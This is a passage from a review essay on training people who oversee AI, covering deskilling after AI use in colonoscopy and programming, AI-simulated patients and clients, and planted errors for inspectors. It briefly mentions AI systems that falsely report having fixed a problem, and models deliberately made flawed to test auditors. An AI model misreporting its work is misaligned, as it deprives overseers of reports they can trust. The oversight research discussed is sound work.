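This leaves σ, the value of a simulated hour relative to a real one, without a usable definition for the rarest events, because there is no comparison group of operators who learned from real meltdowns. Researchers can still test whether people trained in one way do better on unfamiliar cases than people trained in another, which is the practical question. The cases should come from someone outside the training department who doesn't know which faults the trainees have practised. Weapon designers could likewise record their predictions before each new experiment, so that over the years the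 laboratory would learn whether designers who never saw a nuclear test predict as well as those who did.

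## Endoscopists and programmers: unaided skill after working with AI

Pilots, reactor operators and weapon designers worked with automation long before modern AI, so their experience applies to AI overseers only by analogy. Since 2025, researchers have published direct tests of people who work with AI and then have to work without it. Most of the evidence comes from endoscopists and programmers. The endoscopists already had the skill being tested and could lose it, while the programmers were learning something new, so AI could prevent them from developing the skill. Bainbridge's former manual operators and their successors differed in the same way, and the two groups would have needed different training.

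### Four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 installed AI software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Because the clinics were in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

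In roughly three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found adenomas in 22.4% (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Only four doctors improved. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

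The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3% (186 of 734), still below the rate before anyone had the software. If AI helps doctors find adenomas and harmed only their unaided work, the rate on AI days should have been higher than the old rate. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive on all days, and the software made up for only part of the loss. Or something else about those months may have lowered detection both with and without the software. The gap of about three points between AI days and other days could also easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2 by a simple calculation).

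### What else changed that winter

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Poland had also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and those people may have had less disease.

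Workload is another possible explanation. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that busier and more tired doctors could have missed more. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and some of the extra ones presumably took slots previously used for screening. The earlier count also looks suspiciously even across clinics, at 197 to 201 examinations each, so it may not be a good measure of how busy the doctors were.

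Effort is even harder to judge, because the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The doctors knew when the software was off. They may have looked less carefully on those days, or they may have looked just as carefully and seen less.

The trial's method of assignment doesn't solve these problems. After the software arrived, the date decided who got AI, so the comparison between AI days and other days is reasonably fair. But no such rule assigned patients to autumn or winter, and the study had no clinics without AI to show whether detection fell there too. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The clinic with the highest starting detection rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, and a clinic that happens to have an unusually good autumn will usually have a lower rate afterwards.

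Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have missed mostly the less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas they found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, but they found so few that a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

### Three months is short for losing a skill

People who have recently learned a skill can lose a noticeable part of it after three months without practice. But the Polish doctors had decades of experience, and they still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it was introduced. Ordinary skill decay is therefore a poor explanation for a drop of a fifth, and a change in attention is a better one.

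Eye-tracking research supports this. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who responded to the study in a letter, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. They infer that such doctors are "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". Doctors who pick up this habit might keep it when they work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite the nearest evidence from radiology, an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. That experiment shows how attention changes during a session, but not how months of AI use affect a radiologist's skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study.

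In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process they call *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues don't consider this harmful in itself, as long as the hospital preserves the skills that people need when the tool fails. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that they meant their study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should now test whether the effect is real.

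### Reassuring results from Japan and Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one hospital in Yokohama for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The endoscopists' unaided detection did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the hospital introduced AI became better at finding them unaided, while the others showed no significant change.

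An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. It also noted that the team included developers of the software and that the study left out beginners. Over the three years, the endoscopists' growing experience could have improved their skill enough to hide a loss caused by AI.

The patients examined without AI may also have been sicker. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, reports that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, but a cancer is harder to overlook than a tiny polyp. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed from the start. If the unaided doctors had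 more to find, their steady detection rate would be less reassuring than it looks.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which thirteen doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table's Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

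| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software and showed no clear loss of skill after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and rarely used it. If so, they were unlikely to come to depend on it.

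The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but using it didn't detectably improve their ability to find them without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the last phase as in the first, even though the doctors had about 17 more months of experience. But three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a lasting gain or loss.

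As in the nursing trial, finding no significant difference for the experienced doctors doesn't show that there was none. The confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two studies can also both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI from one day to the next, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may fade once AI is gone, as one would expect if the problem is attention. But most overseers will keep working with AI and have to notice its failures without warning, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

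### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers can also rely on AI without having lost a skill. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that when Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers there wrote better code and worked faster, while experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks. Beginners can't gain much skill as soon as they lose access to a chatbot, so they had probably been using it where their own judgement would have served them better.

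To test whether AI stops a skill from forming, researchers need to give people something new to learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two small jobs with it. All of them had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in that code. People need these skills to check code written by AI.

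The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is substantial (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01) and was largest on the questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could be due to chance.

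Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they got stuck more often. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. To fix those, they had to work out the ideas that the quiz later tested. This fits Kapur's findings on the value of struggle.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

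| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed all the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

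Programmers who used AI to understand the library scored about as well as those who had no AI. But they chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The groups were also very small, so this is weak evidence that trainees can keep the assistant if they ask it the right questions. The lowest scores went to people who kept asking AI to check their code, which is worrying for anyone who hopes AI can do the checking while people learn on the job.

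The quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what participants would have known a month later. The participants also had less reason to learn Trio than an employee who would need it again. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need even less human involvement, to do more harm to learning, but they didn't test any.

Catalini and colleagues count every hour of real work equally in their equation, but an hour with AI may build less expertise than an hour without it.

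### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments on simpler tasks. Online participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and a random half could use an assistant based on GPT-5 that had been given the fraction answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three final problems to do alone. Participants could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

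| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

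In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. The gap between the two kinds of users could reflect what kind of person asks for hints, rather than a benefit of asking the right questions. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the group without AI, although both had worked without help. That difference probably reflects what kind of person ignores an assistant.

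People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the experiments are better evidence about effort than about lost skill. They make it more plausible that the Polish doctors changed how hard they looked. The people without AI had just solved a dozen similar problems by themselves, so part of the gap may come from that practice. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and don't know whether the effect would last hours or days.

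Liu and colleagues cite two longer trials with students. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the other, by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework also did worse later.

### Refreshers for experts, a first course for novices

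Relearning is usually fast, so short refreshers may be enough for an expert whose skill has lapsed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to separately track doctors' performance with and without AI.

The second recommendation may matter more. The Polish doctors worked without AI for nearly half of their examinations, far more than any refresher schedule would provide, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, practice alone did not prevent it. Those examinations lacked feedback, because a doctor who misses an adenoma in a real patient normally doesn't find out. A simulator or a recorded examination with known growths can immediately show her what she missed, and no patient has to go without AI for her training.

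A refresher does little for someone who never learned the skill. Ke and colleagues call this failure to learn *never-skilling* in a 2026 article on medical education. A novice needs a first course of practice long enough to make the common mistakes, learn why they were wrong and correct them herself. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose that trainee endoscopists have regular sessions without AI, formal tests of competence and separate teaching on growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. It isn't clear whether AI has to be absent for the whole course. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning some novices to an assistant that explains but never supplies the answer.

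Seniority is a poor guide to which kind of training a programmer needs. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 29 of the 52 programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. A senior engineer may need only a refresher in a language she used for a decade, but a full course in a library she has used only through AI. An employer could tell which she needs by testing her without AI before and after a few practice sessions, since a lapsed skill should recover quickly.

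Employers would also have to make sure people practise without AI when they are supposed to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were meant to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then gave stricter warnings, but about a quarter still used it. They solved the problem only after switching to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

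## Practice with patients and clients simulated by AI

In the experiments with programmers and students, AI did the work that people were supposed to learn from. AI can also play the patient, client or witness on whom a beginner practises, and Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of practice to make up for lost entry-level work. Simulated practice is available at any hour and costs very little, but it is harder to establish whether it teaches people anything they can use on the job.

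### Building a simulated patient

CARE, a counselling simulator that Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, has five main parts:

- *Case file.* One patient is a 35-year-old veteran in court-ordered therapy who wants to see his children again. A family therapist based him on her work with veterans.
- *Role.* A prompt tells a language model, GPT-4o, to play this patient in a typed conversation.
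- *Rules for revealing information.* Experienced counsellors supplied instructions such as "express reluctance to open up", so the learner has to draw the story out.
- *Marking scheme.* A second model, which its developers trained on experts' feedback, checks each of the learner's replies for eight skills, including empathy and asking good questions.
- *Feedback.* The second model also explains what was good or bad about the reply and suggests a better one.

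Without the rules, a language model can be an unconvincing patient. Louie and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5, given only basic instructions, described the patient's feelings in the formal language of a diagnosis. CARE's patients are better because counsellors helped write them, much as experienced technicians supplied the faults for Sherlock.

Simulators for lawyers have a similar design. Runyon's *How AI simulation could reshape legal training and education* describes DepoSim, a tool in which lawyers practise questioning a witness before trial. The AI witness has a fixed set of facts but can answer freely. Another tool, from Stanford, lets instructors make the witness more forgetful, evasive or hostile. The article relies on the developers' accounts and reports no test of either tool.

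### Counsellors who practised with and without feedback

Louie and colleagues recruited 94 people in the US and UK with less than a year of counselling experience. Each talked with one AI patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes and was then tested with a third for ten minutes. During the practice, a randomly chosen group could also read CARE's feedback on their replies. The table shows how the share of replies with each feature changed between the first and last conversations, in percentage points.

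| Share of replies with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 | 0.001 |
| Good reflections (restating what the patient expressed) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 | 0.30 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 | 0.91 |

Feedback made a large difference to empathy. Louie and colleagues also emphasise that only the feedback group improved significantly at reflections and questions, but the differences between the groups on those skills could easily be due to chance.

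Practice alone may not have made anyone less empathetic, because the last patient was less emotionally forthcoming than the first, which could have lowered both groups' scores. Louie and colleagues suggest another explanation. The AI patients resisted suggestions, and both groups learned to make fewer poor ones. But the patients didn't respond differently to empathy, so people who practised without feedback had no reason to keep showing it. If so, a simulator can teach people to neglect skills it doesn't respond to.

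The group without feedback also became more confident in its listening skills, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7. These participants had underestimated their skills relative to others before the practice and slightly overestimated them afterwards. In some jobs, an overseer whose training increased their confidence but not their competence would be worse than having no overseer.

Three experts labelled 370 replies from the study, and Louie and colleagues used these labels to tune and check the programs that scored the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the programs' accuracy at finding each feature ranged from 0.56 to 0.77. The programs had also learned from the same expert comments as the feedback model, so if those comments overvalued some kind of reply, CARE would teach people to write it and the programs would give it high scores.

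The study had no group that practised with people and no group that didn't practise. Participants took the final test with another AI patient, minutes after practising. The study is therefore good evidence that feedback helped with one skill in the short term, but it can't be used to estimate σ.

### How much feedback adds

The nursing trial couldn't separate the effect of simulation from that of debriefing. AI simulators make the two effects easier to separate because researchers can switch the feedback off.

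In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people each had three four-minute conversations in which they tried to comfort AI characters who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Of those who only practiced, 2.9% improved by more than measurement error would explain. The figure was 9.0% for those who also watched two short teaching videos, 21.6% for those who also got personal feedback from an AI coach, and 26.3% for those who got both. Feedback helped many more people than practice alone, but most people didn't measurably improve even with feedback.

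A language model scored these conversations too, but Kumar and colleagues checked its scores against the choices of 150 people, who usually preferred the higher-scoring conversation when the scores differed widely. The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the improved conversation about two-thirds of the time, though the curve they fitted to people's choices implies about 58%.

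In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, Borg, Schiött and colleagues studied 115 medical students in Stockholm who worked through nine virtual patients, some of them played by a talking robot head. About half of the students also received a page of AI feedback after each of five cases. Right afterwards, all the students interviewed a person playing a patient with a rheumatic disease, and human specialists graded them without knowing who had received feedback. The students who had received it averaged 7.39 out of 10 and 97% of them passed, while the others averaged 6.68 and 80% passed.

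The researchers assigned students by hospital and week instead of randomising them individually, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The clearest improvement was in asking the routine questions of a medical history. Getting the diagnosis and treatment plan right would matter more for an overseer, but the feedback didn't cover whether students had done so, and scores for that part of the exam didn't clearly differ between the groups.

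Feedback doesn't always help. *FaciliTrain* (2026) describes a pilot of a tool for people who lead group discussions. Participants learned techniques about as well with AI feedback as by practising on their own.

Learners' opinions are a poor guide to what works. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of CARE, in which 25 graduate psychotherapy students practised by speaking with AI patients over five weeks. After each session, the system randomly chose whether to give feedback and whether to ask the student to reflect on the whole session or on particular replies. Students found feedback combined with reflection on particular replies the most useful, rating it 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for reflection on the whole session without feedback. But they asked fewer good questions in the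 session that followed. Perhaps they were trying techniques that the software didn't score, as the researchers suggest, or perhaps they hadn't learned much.

### Tests away from the AI

Three randomised trials of AI simulators tested learners afterwards with actors or in practical exams. *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested SOPHIE, an AI patient with incurable lung cancer on whom doctors, nurses and students can practise breaking bad news. It compared practising on SOPHIE and receiving feedback to reading about the same skills. *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance* (Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compared about ten weeks of practice on a GPT-4 simulator to standard training. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and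 colleagues, 2026), some British medical students used a simulator called SimPatient in addition to their usual course.

| Trial | People | Who did the rating | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haut and colleagues | 51 | The actor and four blinded reviewers | Gained 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Gained 0.06 |
| Lavigne and colleagues | 247 | Teachers | Median score 11.4 | Median score 10.7 |
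| Wang and colleagues | 50 | Examiners | Gained 11.0 points | Gained 6.1 points |

Part of the SOPHIE group's larger gain may be a rebound from an unusually low first score. The group started at 0.52, compared with 0.59 for the group that only read about the skills, and finished at 0.67, barely above the readers' 0.65. A rebound probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the SOPHIE group still gained more on one of the three skills when Haut and colleagues compared only people with similar starting scores. Even so, the trial shows only that practice with feedback beats reading. A newer study of SOPHIE, *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), found that scores rose from one AI conversation to the next. It had no comparison group and, as its researchers acknowledge, doesn't establish whether the skills last or carry over to real patients.

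Lavigne and colleagues provide the best evidence of a benefit, but the benefit is modest, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.2 points. The SimPatient trial is far too small to show whether the extra practice helped, since the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 13.6 points worse to 22.4 points better.

None of these trials shows what happens when AI practice replaces work with real patients. The closest evidence comes from trials in which it replaced people playing patients. Wang and colleagues summarise two, with opposite results. In one, 56 students trained with either GPT-simulated patients or ordinary role play, and the AI group averaged 87 on a practical exam, compared with 74 for the role-play group. In the other, Tyrrell and colleagues randomised 378 students to train with an AI patient or an actor. Both groups rated their own skills higher after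 training, but the improvement was slightly larger among students who trained with an actor.

### Patients who are too easy or too consistent

Chatbots are usually polite and cooperative, which makes them bad at playing difficult people. SimPatient's model had instructions to be "reluctant to volunteer information", but Wang and colleagues found that it produced few emotional cues or changes of direction. They think this may have given students "easy practice and early success" and could explain why the AI group didn't clearly do better. Users of SOPHIE also complained about stock phrases such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions", which few people would say after learning that they are dying.

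Telling the model to be difficult can create a different problem. CARE's patients turned down advice so consistently that one participant thought they were stuck in a loop. The participant pointed out that real people would soon pretend to like a suggestion "just to get you to shut up". A counsellor who has practised only on patients who refuse openly may not recognise false agreement. Overseers of AI need a similar skill, since an AI system can report that it has fixed a problem when it hasn't.

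Timing can also mislead trainees. CARE's patients replied almost instantly, and some participants felt so rushed that they asked for information they had already been given. In *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, Pico, Evain and colleagues warn that speeding up or slowing down a simulated case can teach trainees to make decisions that would be wrong in a real clinic. They recommend realism only in the features that matter for the skill being taught.

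For overseers, those features include the mess in real files. A real file may have a missing page, two contradictory dates and ten irrelevant pages, and part of the skill is working out what matters. A language model asked to invent a case will probably produce a tidier one, in which most details are there for a reason. Developers could start from real, anonymised files instead, but someone would have to keep producing and collecting them.

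Most of these simulators used older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Today's models can probably play a patient more convincingly, but that doesn't guarantee better cases or more accurate marks.

### Marks that only roughly match a teacher's

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI marks with teachers' marks for 92 medical students in Beijing. The average marks were similar, but a teacher's mark for an individual student could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points below the AI's to 7.5 points above it. That range is wide, given that half of the students scored between about 90 and 95 out of 100.

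The AI's agreement with the teachers was 0.54 for gathering information and only 0.29 for communication, where 1 is perfect agreement. Information gathering is marked mostly with a checklist of about 40 items, while marking communication requires judgement. Some teachers were also noticeably stricter than others, so their marks weren't a perfect standard. Gao and colleagues report that the AI was relatively generous to weaker students, but its lowest mark was 77 and the teachers' lowest was 84, so it isn't clear whether the AI marked these students too high or too low. They consider the AI's marks good enough for practice but not for deciding who passes.

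Some of CARE's feedback was wrong. One participant was criticised for assuming how a patient felt, although the patient had stated the feeling. Another received advice to do what the feedback had just criticised. These learners noticed the errors, but beginners can't be expected to catch every mistake made by the system teaching them.

### Learning the trainer's blind spots

A participant with experience of addiction work found a more serious gap in CARE. In the veteran's case, the feedback kept recommending empathy, while this participant was worried about the children and would have called child protection services. The participant already knew what to look for, but a novice who had learned the job from CARE might have worked on empathy and never thought about the children's safety.

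This matters even more if the learner's job is to oversee a similar AI system. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI checker misses 10 of every 100 errors and a human reviewer misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, about two errors get past both. If the reviewer learned from the same model and misses everything it misses, all ten get past both. The reviewer may still miss only 20 errors when tested alone, but catches none of the ones the AI misses, which is where a second opinion is most needed.

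There is little evidence on how often this happens. The psychotherapy students reconsidered 17 replies after seeing AI feedback and changed 15, copying the AI's version word for word in five cases and combining it with their own in ten. Kumar and colleagues found hardly any signs that their participants had started to sound like a language model. Participants rarely copied the coach's full phrases, and their replies remained much more varied than those of AI models given the same task. This is reassuring about style, but people who use their own words can still overlook the same things as the model that taught them.

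Researchers could test for this by asking people trained with one model to review faulty work from that model and from an unrelated one. If they missed more of the first model's mistakes than people trained by humans did, the training would have made them worse at overseeing that model. Until someone runs this test, it seems sensible to train people with more than one model and to let experienced people choose some of the cases.

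### A practice bank for junior examiners

Most of these simulators train people to do a job, but bank examiners judge other people's work, so a simulator for examiners comes closer to training overseers. In *The Dojo*, mhsu2112, a newsletter writer who once led an examination of the largest US investment banks for the Securities and Exchange Commission, worries that AI will take over the routine tasks that junior examiners learn from. In *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, the same writer expects AI to automate a wide range of supervisory tasks.

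The proposed answer is a simulated examination of a bank's *value-at-risk* model, which estimates how much the bank could lose on its trades in bad market conditions. mhsu2112 described the goal to two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, without giving them any rules or examination manuals. Each model planned a simulator, and coding agents then built both. The project took one person a day and a half, a tiny fraction of the work that went into the Digital Tutor. The free credit that Anthropic gives new users pays for dozens of sessions with the Claude version.

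In that version, called the Dojo, the bank's model uses only the past 12 months of market data, so after a quiet year it could badly underestimate the risk. The trainee first picks out the model's weaknesses from a list of plausible options, and a simulated boss comments on the choices. The trainee then interviews the bank's head of market risk, who gives smooth but evasive answers. The boss advises, "Watch for what she redirects from." The GPT version, Project Asterion, has less of a story but covers more of the examination process.

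This is a better exercise for an overseer than most of the medical ones, because the trainee has to find out what is wrong with someone else's work while that person tries to steer her away from the problem. But it is a prototype, and no trial has tested whether it makes anyone a better examiner. mhsu2112 had spent years questioning real risk managers, and so could tell that the simulated one was being evasive. Someone without that experience would have trouble telling a realistic evasion from an answer the AI got wrong. mhsu2112 also had the two models compare the simulators. Their comparisons agreed on each simulator's strengths, but neither comparison identified what both simulators had left out that a real examination would have included.

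Nobody appears to have published a study that follows people trained on AI-simulated patients or clients into the job. A systematic review by Jiang (2026) lists long-term studies among the main gaps in research on AI patients. One trial may soon provide some evidence, though its participants will be bankers and not examiners. According to the registration of *Evaluating Avatar-Based Practice Simulation in Staff Development*, Savva, Wang and Zhang (2026) planned to give 187 of 950 new trainees at a global investment bank practice with simulated people, starting in July 2026. The trial will compare the trainees' later performance ratings and how many stay in their jobs, and is due to end in September 2027.

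## Inspectors and AI auditors who practise on planted errors

A trainee bank examiner in the Dojo can safely assume that the simulated risk model has weaknesses, because the exercise depends on them. Most real inspectors check material that is nearly all sound. Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and doctors who screen healthy women for breast cancer find it in about one in a hundred. Their employers therefore plant known faults, either in the ordinary workload or in separate tests. A planted error lets an inspector find out quickly whether she was right, which real work rarely does. AI developers now test their auditors similarly, using models they have deliberately made flawed.

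### Measuring detection

An inspector's *hit rate* is the share of faulty cases she flags, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases she flags. The hit rate alone is misleading, because someone who flags everything catches every fault. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. An inspector with 80% hits and 10% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. If she flagged sound and faulty cases at the same rate, her d′ would be 0.

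| Inspector | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| B | 95% | 60% | 1.39 |
| C | 60% | 2% | 2.31 |

Inspector B catches the most faults but is the worst at telling faulty cases from sound ones. Inspector C is slightly better than A at telling them apart, but needs more evidence before she flags anything. Psychologists call the amount of evidence an inspector needs the *criterion*. An employer can often shift it just by asking people to be more or less cautious, whereas raising d′ usually takes training.

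Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which makes some results look better than they are. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* reports that radiographers who had trained for six months caught 73% of the cancers in a test. They also flagged about half of the women without cancer, so their d′ was only about 0.6.

### People miss more faults when faults are rare

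In an experiment with artificial baggage images, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the *low-prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts in criterion, so the average may be too high. Professionals were not clearly less affected than novices.

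A stricter criterion alone can make an inspector miss many more errors. Suppose inspector A becomes so reluctant to flag anything that her false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%. If her d′ stays at 2.12, her hit rate falls from 80% to 42%.

A course in which half of the cases are faulty can therefore give a false picture of how trainees will perform at work. They get used to finding faults and readily flag cases. If one AI output in a hundred is faulty at work, they may soon miss a far larger share of faults than they did on the course. In most experiments, rare targets appear in 2% to 5% of cases, so it is less clear what happens when faults are rarer than that.

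Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, the feedback is nearly always that there was nothing to find. An overseer who approves 200 sound outputs and is told each time that she was right may learn mainly that approving is safe.

Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This fits the finding that airline pilots whose minds wandered made more navigation errors. The study puts less weight on the criterion than Caruso and colleagues do.

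### Planted targets help people find similar ones

Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets more often, mostly without success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

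*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets could work without interrupting the job. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the others and told the students after each extra display whether they had found it. The students then missed fewer of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. A separate block of practice halfway through worked about as well.

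In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared among the planted targets. The more often a letter was planted, the more people improved at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look for the planted letter's features rather than to search more thoroughly in general. Similarly, planting security holes in AI-written code could make reviewers better at finding them without helping them notice other kinds of error, such as a wrong tax rate.

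Becker and colleagues conclude that planting worked because it made targets seem more common. Feedback apparently mattered less. One display in six was planted, which raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. An employer that copied this ratio would use a sixth of its reviewers' capacity on material whose faults it already knew.

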